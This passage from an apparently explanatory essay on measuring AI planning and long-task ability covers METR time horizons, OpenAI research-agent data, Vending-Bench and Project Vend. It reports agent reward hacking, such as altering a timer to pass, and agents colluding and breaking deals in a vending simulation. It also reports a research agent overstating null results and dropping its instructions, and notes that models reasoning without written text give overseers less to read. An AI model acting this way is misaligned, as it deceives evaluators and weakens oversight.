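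Scores have risen very quickly since then. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% on a different harness. The foundation reported both GPT-6 Astra results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The second harness used features designed by OpenAI to manage the model's context. Context management can matter a great deal in a game with hidden rules, because an agent that discovers on turn 12 that blue tiles open doors has to discover it again if it no longer has that information on turn 80. The 37-point difference shows how much a planner's performance can depend on the software around it.

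The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair figure for comparing models because the standard harness doesn't favour any provider. The 99.9% figure better reflects what Astra can do with software built for it. By either figure, the near-zero scores from March no longer showed what AI systems could do by September.

### Planning without written reasoning

Language models can also plan without writing anything down. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it". Before the model wrote the second line, its activations represented possible rhymes, including "rabbit" and "habit". It then wrote a line ending in "rabbit".

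The researchers then suppressed the representation of "rabbit", and the model wrote a line that ended in "habit" instead. When they inserted "green", it wrote a line leading up to that word. Like the interventions on the chess network, these results are good evidence that the model was using the information. It was planning only one line ahead, though, and choosing a rhyme is much easier than most decisions in a long job.

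*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) describes a much broader test of what a model can do without a written chain of thought. The researchers gave Astra 37 sets of tasks, including mathematics, code and puzzles, and told it to answer immediately. They roughly estimate that its 50% time horizon is between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, had an estimated time horizon of 3 minutes.

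The estimate for Astra depends heavily on hypothetical tasks. Astra got at least 98% on ten of the sets, and there were too few long tasks to show where it would start to fail. The 31 real sets with short answers alone gave an estimate of two and a half hours, with no meaningful upper limit. The researchers then added ten hypothetical sets of tasks that would take humans between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. When they varied the number and length of the hypothetical tasks, the median estimate ranged from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours.

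At an 80% success rate, the time horizon was only about a minute and a half, even with the imaginary tasks included. So Astra can answer some surprisingly long questions at once, but it isn't reliable on tasks close to 19 minutes long.

The puzzle scores say more about planning than the overall estimate does:

| Puzzle, answered without written reasoning | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
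| Tower of London (a relative of the Tower of Hanoi) | 37% | 70% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen (an arithmetic grid puzzle) | 3% | 15% |

Astra also followed chains of up to ten lookups without an error. It appears to carry out many more dependent steps internally than GPT-5.5, but still does badly on puzzles where many constraints interact. Adding irrelevant text to the prompt helped with some tasks. When the researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 to each prompt, Astra's score on competition mathematics rose by about 12 percentage points, presumably because the extra tokens let it do more calculation.

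Astra's 19-minute time horizon doesn't mean that it plans 19 minutes ahead. Some questions take people a long time because they have to work out something the model has already learned. The result matters more to people who rely on a model's written reasoning to find out what it is planning, because they have less to read when the model can do more without writing.

### What puzzles leave out

All of these puzzles except ARC-AGI-3 come with an exact world model, as chess does. The discs in the Tower of Hanoi have no hidden properties that could change the result of a move, and the blocks move only when the planner moves them.

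A carefully designed puzzle is guaranteed to have a solution, but a real task may not have one. A conference organiser may find that no hall in the city is both large enough and within her budget, and then have to decide whether to invite fewer people, raise the ticket price or move the date.

In other ways, puzzles are stricter than real work. One illegal move invalidates a Tower of Hanoi solution, whereas an event organiser can usually correct a wrong date with another email. Many of the tests also forbid tools that a sensible worker would use, such as a program to work out the moves for 15 discs or a tape measure to find the length of a corridor.

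## Measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can finish

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced METR's time horizon, which is based on how long a skilled person needs for a task. It is an alternative to counting moves, which is a poor way to measure difficulty even in puzzles. Most paid work can't be divided into moves.

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post about the same work, explains why the time a task takes people is a sensible measure of its difficulty for agents. Agents often had the skills and knowledge for each step of a task but had trouble putting many steps together. Tasks that take people longer should therefore be harder for agents too, and on METR's software tasks they were.

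### From human times to a curve

METR gets from a set of tasks to a time horizon in five stages.

1. *Tasks.* The test suite that METR introduced in January 2026, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. *Human times.* METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one hour and four hours would make a two-hour task.
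3. *Agent runs.* METR first chooses a harness for the model on a small set of practice tasks. The agent then attempts each test task six times, with a limit on time and tokens.
4. *Curve.* METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time.
5. *Reading.* The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% time horizon is where it passes through 80%.

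The curve has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

where *p* is the chance of success and *t* is the human time. METR estimates α and β separately for each agent. A higher α means a more capable agent, and a higher β means that its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer.

METR first estimated that GPT-5 could finish tasks 2 hours 17 minutes long 50% of the time and tasks 25 minutes long 80% of the time, according to *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a post on the forum LessWrong. A logistic curve through those two points has a β of about 0.56, so the odds of success fall by a factor of about 1.8 each time the task doubles in length. The predicted success rate is 94% on a five-minute task and 26% on an eight-hour one.

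### What the number means

A time horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a person, not by how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. They can often write a program in one go, while a person would write and test it in stages.

A time horizon doesn't measure how many steps ahead an agent plans. METR's typical example of a long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals a new problem. The agent needs to keep track of what it has already tried, but it doesn't have to foresee the tenth problem while it works on the first. An agent that replans well could have a 12-hour time horizon while planning only a few steps ahead.

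METR also excludes jobs that are long only because they contain many separate parts. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each take one. Organising a conference is a long task in METR's sense because the choice of hall affects the catering, the programme and the budget.

The contractors in METR's comparison have about five years of relevant experience on average, but they have never seen the task before. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less time.

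### The trend up to spring 2026

Lee lists METR's estimates for some of the best-known models:

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |

GPT-5's value is higher here than in METR's first estimate because METR re-estimated it with the larger suite. METR (2026) re-estimated values for 14 of the 33 models it had measured, and most of the new values were within the old confidence intervals.

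METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or roughly tripled every year. Using the January suite, *METR Time Horizons* estimates that they have more recently grown about tenfold per year. The post predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027, when training by trial and error would already take up a sizeable share of developers' computing budgets.

By then the estimates for the best models had become very uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. To locate the 50% point, METR needs both tasks that an agent can do and tasks that it can't. But most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. In May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart, with a notice that values above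 16 hours were unreliable.

### The update of November 2026

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues presented METR's newest evidence on how well public models can do the kinds of work involved in AI research. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

METR added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the technology news site The Information as reporting that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

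The two figures fit the earlier data. A doubling time of 3.6 months means growth of about ten times a year, the same pace as in January. OpenAI began to release Astra seven months after Anthropic released Opus 4.6, and seven months of growth at this rate would turn 12 hours into about 46. Opus 4.6's interval is wide, so such close agreement must be partly luck. Still, the slowdown that *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not appeared by November.

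The update also included more open-ended tasks, whose answers no program can check, and the models did much worse on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks, based on an article in MIT Technology Review. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs and reportedly considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

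Designing a test of AI systems is more like planning a product launch than fixing a program. The model has to decide what is worth measuring, guess how future models will behave and notice when a test could be passed in an unintended way. It learns only much later, if at all, whether the test was good. Developers can't easily train a model to do this work by rewarding good results, because nobody can score millions of attempts quickly. They can score code and mathematics that quickly, which is probably why models have improved much faster in those areas.

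Two tasks are a small sample for assessing judgement, and many capable people would fail at their first attempt to produce a design that METR's own staff would use. The comparison with people on the philosophical arguments is therefore more informative, although scoring an argument requires little planning. Sayash Kapoor, one of the researchers behind the reliability measures described earlier, welcomed the move towards creative tasks and was not surprised that models fell short.

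### From 50% to 80%

In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model for converting one success rate into another. He suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate as a task goes on, much as radioactive atoms decay. If an agent has a 50% chance of getting through a one-hour task, it has a 25% chance with a two-hour task and 12.5% with a three-hour one. In general,

p = 2^(−t/h)

where *h* is the 50% time horizon, or half-life. (This is the formula *p* to the power *H* again, with hours instead of steps.)

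Setting *p* = 0.8 gives *t* = 0.32*h*, so the 80% time horizon should be about a third of the 50% one. An agent with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours should succeed at 80% of 3.9-hour tasks.

The table compares this prediction with METR's published values. The Claude 3.7 Sonnet figures are METR's, as cited in *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), and the Claude Opus 4.6 figures are METR's first estimates, from February 2026.

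| Model | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon | Ratio | 80% value at a constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.36 | 18 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 | 44 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 0.07 | 4 hours 40 minutes |

The constant-failure-rate model fits Claude 3.7 Sonnet well but Claude Opus 4.6 badly. In March METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered its estimate of the task length at which Opus 4.6 succeeds 50% of the time to about 12 hours. With a constant failure rate, the task length for 80% success would still be 3.9 hours, more than three times METR's figure of roughly one hour.

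Differences between tasks can explain a gap like this. Suppose half of an agent's tasks suit it and have a half-life of 100 hours, while the other half don't and have a half-life of one hour. The agent fails at a constant rate on each kind. Across all the tasks, its success rate falls to 80% at 44 minutes and to 50% at 4.9 hours. The ratio of these two times is 0.15, though it would be 0.32 for either kind alone. The tasks that don't suit the agent pull its success rate below 80% early, and the others keep it near 50% for a long time.

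In METR's repeated runs, GPT-5's success rate varied widely between tasks of similar length. It always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every run, all six runs of a task would have the same result only 3% of the time.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's runs on a task either all succeeded or all failed. METR's type of curve would predict about 60% if the chance of success depended only on how long the task takes humans.

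An agent with a one-hour time horizon at 80% can probably do most one-hour jobs nearly every time and a few almost never, rather than having a 20% risk of failure on every job. A few trial runs of a job will usually show which kind it is.

Because tasks differ so much, nobody can tell from a time horizon how an agent's risk of failure changes while it works. An agent might be most likely to fail at the start, when it could misunderstand the task, or near the end, when its context is full of earlier mistakes. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reanalyses about 65,000 runs published by METR and argues that very different patterns of risk can produce the same curve. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish these patterns, but only under assumptions that the data can't confirm, for example that long tasks vary in difficulty as much as short ones do.

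### Why there is no 99% time horizon

The psychologist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, considers a 50% success rate much too low a bar. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, a response to the excitement about Mythos Preview, he pointed out that there are no results at 95% or 99%. Even if a model has outgrown METR's tasks at 50%, he argues, it can still improve a lot at higher rates. He is clearly right that the higher rates matter more for a job such as paying invoices.

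METR gives practical reasons for not publishing a 99% time horizon. It would need many more tasks, since a handful of failures in 228 tasks would decide the result. The tasks would also have to be very short, which makes them hard to design and time. And there could be almost no faulty tasks, because if the scoring program for 2% of them rejected correct answers, even a perfect agent would never reach 99%.

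Extending the existing curves to 99% success gives unreliable estimates of task length, because the result depends almost entirely on the choice of formula. With METR's February values for Claude Opus 4.6, the logistic curve reaches 99% at tasks of about nine seconds. Assuming a constant failure rate, with the same task length at 50% success, gives about 13 minutes.

METR expects the 99% time horizon to grow at about the same pace as the 50% and 80% horizons, because the trends for those two are very similar. That is a reasonable guess, but the current length of the 99% horizon is still unknown.

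### How good the human times are

Every time horizon depends on how long people took to finish the tasks, and critics have attacked this part of the method most. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its own peers. METR does recruit mainly through its staff's professional networks, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). Candidates need a degree from one of the world's top 100 universities or more than three years of relevant experience, and they have to pass a qualifying task. These people are probably faster than the average programmer.

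People typically make about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few successful attempts, or none it could use, so it relied on an expert's estimate of the task's length.

METR's estimates of how long tasks take people likely have errors in both directions. METR thinks its times are too long for an expert who does such work every day, because its contractors start with little background knowledge. But METR averages only successful attempts, which tends to make the times too short. If three people finish a task in two hours and a fourth gives up after six, the task counts as two hours long.

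In another LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimates how much these problems affect time horizons. Including the failed attempts raised time horizons by 28–47%, which would turn 12 hours into 15 to 18. If METR's testers were all faster, or all slower, than other people by the typical difference between individuals, time horizons would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. A measured 12 hours could then mean anything from about 5 to 28.

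The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If everyone METR hired is twice as fast as a typical programmer, all the time horizons are half as long as they should be, but they still double as often. But ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest people. If it did, the longest tasks would look shorter than they are, and time horizons would be growing faster than METR reports.

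### The flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes

In fitting its curve, METR assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, tested this assumption on METR's 228 tasks. They used item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers, with AI models as the students and tasks as the questions. They then fitted a flexible curve to compare each task's estimated difficulty with its human time.

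In this suite, the difficulty of tasks for agents rose steadily with the time humans needed over most of the range, but it was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. An agent therefore needs much less improvement to extend its time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Nguyen and Fithian tested the new curves by fitting them to part of the data and predicting the rest. Both of their statistical models beat a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the improvement came from AI models with time horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which mostly date from the GPT-4 era. Some of the new estimates for these AI models were outside METR's original confidence intervals. The methods gave nearly the same estimates for the strongest AI models, so the reanalysis gives no reason to change the 12-hour figure for Claude Opus 4.6.

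The upward trend remains under Nguyen and Fithian's method, which gives each AI model an ability score that doesn't depend on human time. When they rescaled these scores to fit METR's chart, the two sets of points were almost identical. METR's chart may therefore be a better measure of general ability on these tasks than of how many minutes of human work a model can do.

The longest tasks in their data take a person about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why difficulty should keep rising at the same rate beyond that. It could level off again, for example if a 100-hour task mostly contains more work of the same kind, or rise steeply if such a task requires decisions that shorter ones never do. The November update includes tasks in this range, so a claim that a model can do a week's work needs the same check on the new tasks.

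### Runs in which the agent cheats

An agent can sometimes get a passing score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, an agent asked to make a program faster might change the timer instead. METR checks its runs for reward hacking using language models, keyword searches and manual inspection. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them.

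How evaluators score runs with cheating can change the result a lot. Suppose an agent honestly completes 40% of eight-hour tasks and cheats on another 15%. Counting cheating as success gives a 55% success rate and a 50% time horizon longer than eight hours. The success rate falls to 40% if cheating counts as failure, or 47% if those runs are left out, and either way the time horizon is shorter than eight hours. None of these methods is obviously correct, because an agent that cheated might have been able to do the task honestly.

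The effect is largest for the newest models, whose curves are the flattest. With the February values for Claude Opus 4.6, shifting the whole curve up just enough to raise success on 14.5-hour tasks from 50% to 55% would increase the 50% time horizon from 14.5 to 21 hours. Any error that affects a few per cent of runs, such as a faulty task or a token limit that stops the agent too early, has a similar effect.

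### Clean tasks and messy work

Witkin's other main objection is that METR's tasks are unlike real work, and he supports it with METR's own list of differences. A program has to be able to score every task, which leaves little room for value judgements. The agent doesn't have to cooperate or compete with anyone. Few tasks require it to use a limited resource carefully, and very few penalise mistakes. A conference organiser, by contrast, has to work within a fixed budget, negotiate with a hotel and pay non-refundable deposits.

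METR also rates its tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, and the average score is 3.2. METR reported in its original paper that agents did worse on the messier tasks, which supports Witkin's point. No task scores higher than 8, so the suite can't measure how much worse agents would do on a task that scored 14.

Measured performance also depends on how the work is judged. A program that passes its automatic tests may still be badly documented or hard for others to maintain. In a later study, METR found that agents scored substantially lower when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests. The overall judgement is the relevant one for a company that wants to use the code.

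METR found similar exponential growth in several other domains, but from very different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If an agent can do 40-hour software tasks, its time horizon in a domain two orders of magnitude behind would be 24 minutes.

Human time may be the wrong scale for some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's study of questions about videos, where human time predicted success poorly. A person has to watch the whole video to answer even an easy question about it. They also cite a 2026 study by Mertens and colleagues, which found only a weak relationship between human time and AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

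Witkin is right that a time horizon can't be applied to ordinary jobs, but he goes too far in concluding that METR's results reveal almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. The same tasks and scoring show a very large improvement since 2023, and the uncertainty in the human times hardly affects the estimate of how fast it happened. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses companies' internal records to make a case similar to Witkin's, but credits METR with trying to close the gap between its tasks and ordinary work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, in the same autumn that METR's chart reached a time horizon of a working week.

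## Records of agents at work in companies and long simulations

OpenAI's success rate of 46% comes from requests its researchers made to coding agents during ordinary work, rather than from tasks designed as a test. A researcher might ask an agent to find out why a training run has stalled, or to rewrite part of the software that delivers a model's answers to customers. The agent has to work with the existing code and half-finished experiments.

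### Research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI published these estimates in November 2026. They count only tasks that agents completed without human help.

| Estimated time for a person | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The November estimates use an updated version of a method that OpenAI described in a September report. For that report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded, grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need, and left out tasks with an uncertain outcome.

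Errors by an automatic judge can easily shift the results by a few points. If agents really succeeded on 40% of the tasks and the judge counted one in ten failures as a success, the reported rate would be 46%.

OpenAI also warned that part of the rise since March may come from changes in what researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). The kind of work makes a very large difference:

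| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs and serves models | 25% |

(The second and fourth figures are from a Russian summary of the report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).) If researchers delegated only monitoring and serving code, an increase in monitoring from a fifth of the tasks to three fifths would raise the overall success rate from 36% to 57%, even with no improvement in the agents.

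The mix can also change the other way, because people give better agents harder jobs. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports on the use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The share of individual users who sent it at least one task of more than eight hours grew nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but a three-hour task in October may still have been harder than a three-hour task in March.

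Monitoring probably suits agents because it needs little lookahead. A training run may last for days, but the agent can respond to each reading as it arrives. Serving code, by contrast, has many parts that must work together, and a poor early choice may not cause visible trouble until much later.

The success rates also fall more slowly with task length than they would if the agents failed at a constant rate. At a constant rate, an agent that completes 46% of three-hour tasks would complete 21% of six-hour tasks, but OpenAI's agents completed 35% of those lasting four to eight hours. As with METR's tasks, this is probably because the agents are better suited to some jobs than to others.

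In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for human direction, and over the preceding six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

### Minutes or hours

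Google published a similar chart for a single period when it released its model Gemini 4 Argon. In its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google concludes that AI has not significantly accelerated its AI research and development from end to end. Some parts are becoming automated, but people remain involved.

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, the commentator Ramez Naam uses data from Google and OpenAI to argue that agents in real work are reliable for minutes, not hours. He puts the 80% time horizon at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. He estimates that the same models' time horizons on METR's scale would be about six hours (41 times the Google figure) and nine hours (33 times the OpenAI figure).

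OpenAI's own success rates give a similar result. A logistic curve through the two October rates, with each group of tasks placed at the middle of its range, gives a 50% time horizon of 2.2 hours and an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes. The 80% figure is only a rough check because it is far below the length of the shortest tasks used to fit the curve.

The six- and nine-hour figures are less certain because Naam extrapolated them. He started from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and used a rule of thumb that every five points on the index double the 80% time horizon. The highest 80% value he cites from METR's own chart is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview. Four hours is 15 times his figure for OpenAI and 27 times his figure for Google. The companies' latest models are newer than Mythos Preview, so a fair comparison would probably give larger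 ratios.

The human times may not be comparable either, because METR's testers are new to the code they work on. Naam accepts that they could take up to ten times as long as an expert insider. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could then take one of METR's testers 2 hours 40 minutes. Naam's 33-fold gap would shrink to about threefold, and the gap to METR's 4 hours to 1.5-fold.

Tenfold is the top of the range, though, and OpenAI's September description refers only to the time "a human would take". This correction doesn't apply if the estimates assume a competent engineer who is new to the code.

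The tasks also differ, because METR's have clear instructions and can all be solved, while a researcher may unknowingly ask for something impossible. Removing impossible requests from OpenAI's data would raise the 80% time horizon on the rough curve from 16 minutes to 26 if they made up 10% of requests, and to 44 if they made up 20%. Naam argues that his conclusion holds despite this uncertainty, and even 44 minutes is far short of nine hours.

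Naam is therefore right that, in practice, these agents can't be expected to have an 80% chance of completing an arbitrary two-hour research task. His claim that METR's charts are wrong is less convincing, because differences in who timed the tasks and which tasks were included could explain much of the gap.

He also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict. The same rough curves, fitted to March and October, support his claim at 80%, where the time horizon rises only from 13 to 16 minutes. But at 50% it rises from 51 minutes to 2.2 hours, doubling about every five months. If two data points for each month are enough to judge by, the agents became much better at tasks they used to fail but only slightly more reliable on short ones.

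Agents can speed up research even when their 80% time horizons are short. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours to do, but only half an hour to explain and check. If an agent has a 46% chance of success, delegating the task saves almost an hour on average, as long as the researcher notices the failures. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses METR's investigation at Anthropic in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, or AI speeding up its own development). METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI's contribution to research, but Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of it.

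### A year with a vending machine

Company records mostly cover separate tasks that last a few hours. The testing company Andon Labs built Vending-Bench, a simulated business with one vending machine, to see what happens when one agent stays in charge for months. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers, orders goods by email, sets prices and keeps the machine stocked. None of these decisions is hard, but the agent has to keep making them sensibly over a very long run.

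In the first results, from early 2025, Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200 in cash and stock over five runs. A person who tried it once finished with $844. But Claude's worst run ended with $476, less than it started with, and every model had some runs that went badly wrong.

The breakdowns often began with a small mistake about a delivery. In one run, Claude assumed that an order had arrived and tried to stock the machine, but the goods weren't there yet. It concluded that the business had failed and declared it closed, though it could have tried again the next day. When the simulation went on charging $2 a day, Claude treated the fee as theft and tried to report it to the FBI.

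Running out of context doesn't seem to explain these failures, because Andon Labs found no clear link between when runs broke down and when the model's context filled up. The failures look more like the effect Sinha and colleagues found in the adding task, where a record full of errors led to more errors.

The second version of Vending-Bench is harder. *Vending-Bench 2*, a page from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, describes runs that last a simulated year, with scores averaged over five runs per model. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, and deliveries can be late or fail. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an unofficial summary, adds that payments are irreversible and that the agent goes bankrupt after missing ten daily fees. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and at least 60 million tokens, but the agent's context holds only about 69,000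 tokens, so the agent has to use notes and reminders to carry information across months.

Scores rose quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished with about $570 on average, barely more than its starting money. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached about $3,800, Gemini 3 Pro about $5,500 and, in early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 about $8,000. All four had the same rules and tools, so better models probably account for most of the difference.

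Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn about $63,000 in a year, nearly eight times what Opus 4.6 made. To earn that much, an agent has to work out what sells, compare suppliers and bargain hard, as well as stay in business. The best agents in early 2026 could keep a simple business going for a simulated year but still managed it rather badly.

In the most recent test, from the summer of 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines on a simulated busy street in San Francisco and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182. Opus 5 broke 11 agreements with its rivals, according to *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026). The balance isn't directly comparable with earlier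 results, because each machine's income now depended on its rivals' prices.

Even a year of vending requires less foresight than its length suggests. If the agent orders too much lemonade in June, it can order less in July. Most of its mistakes cost a few dollars, and it gets new sales figures every day, so it can correct nearly everything by replanning, except a large payment to a dishonest supplier. A conference organiser has far fewer chances to learn from results, and she has to make some of her biggest decisions at the start.

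### Claude runs a real shop

Andon Labs also put agents in charge of real machines. By August 2025 it had installed seven in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). The agents decided what to stock, what to charge and where to buy. Customers could request new products over the office chat system, and Andon Labs' staff did physical work such as restocking, for a fee.

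The best-known of these shops was Project Vend, at Anthropic's office in San Francisco. In its first phase, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop for about a month in the spring of 2025. Claude was good at finding suppliers of unusual products, but the shop lost money. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only promised to keep the request in mind. It bought metal cubes, which had become a joke among the staff, and sold them for less than they cost. It also told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist.

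Customers repeatedly talked Claude into discounts. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when nearly all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced a plan to end the discounts, but within days it was offering them again. It could make a sensible plan but did not stick to it when the next customer asked for a favour. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) attributes the losses to mistakes and exploitable discounts that compounded.

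In the second phase, later in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs switched to newer Claude models and gave the agent better tools for tracking stock, costs and customers. They told it to check prices and delivery times before quoting a price. They also added an agent to act as chief executive and another to sell branded clothing and gifts. The shop's results improved, and it lost money in far fewer weeks.

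IntuitionLabs points out that the model, tools, instructions and roles all changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. Anthropic gave much of the credit to the checking procedure. The AI chief executive was less useful. It was supposed to impose financial discipline, but it approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same underlying model as the agent it supervised, so it was probably open to the same arguments.

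The checking procedure helps with planning because it makes the agent look up the facts before making a promise. Claude could still misjudge demand for metal cubes, but it was less likely to sell them below cost if it had just looked up what they cost. A rule like this is easy to write for a shop, where everyone knows which facts matter, but would be much harder to write for work that mostly consists of finding the relevant facts.

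People could still trick the shop after its structure improved. In the second phase, Claude was willing to agree to a contract for the future delivery of onions at a fixed price, until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures. Most of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing Claude, so the shop faced more deliberate trickery than an ordinary one would. But these customers were also unusually tolerant of late deliveries and strange emails.

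### Six days on an unpublished question

Research is harder to supervise with a checklist, because a researcher has to decide what would count as an answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested an agent on this kind of work, using two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but hadn't yet made public. They gave the agent the main question from each paper and asked it to write a paper worth publishing. The original authors then graded the results as they would any conference submission.

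Kirgis and colleagues call this design a shadow evaluation. Its advantages are that the agent can't find the answer online and that the judges have spent months on the same question. The agent was based on Claude Opus 4.8. For each question, it had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, further credit for experiments, and full web access.

The agent completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected that the choices of data and experiments were poorly justified, the conclusions didn't follow from the evidence, and the writing was dense. The highest single mark was 3 out of 4, for one paper's originality.

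The agent first proposed directions much like those the original authors had taken. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an AI as Normal Technology essay by members of the same team, reports that the reviewers found these proposals impressive. The agent then rejected its own ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. It presented null results as substantive findings, although the tests may have been too small to detect an effect.

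In both runs, the agent dropped its most ambitious aims within the first 10 of 144 hours and never fundamentally changed its approach again. It finished with hours to spare and more than half of its model budget unspent, although it could see its spending and its instructions encouraged it to use the rest. The length of the task therefore can't have been the main obstacle.

The agent sent its drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and they never recommended acceptance. They raised many of the problems that the human reviewers later found. The agent added caveats to its findings but made only small changes to its plan. Unlike the archive-collecting agent, which had no sign that it had missed anything, this agent had received largely accurate criticism.

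It also stopped following some of its instructions, including rules about how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. Both papers broke the conference's technical requirements.

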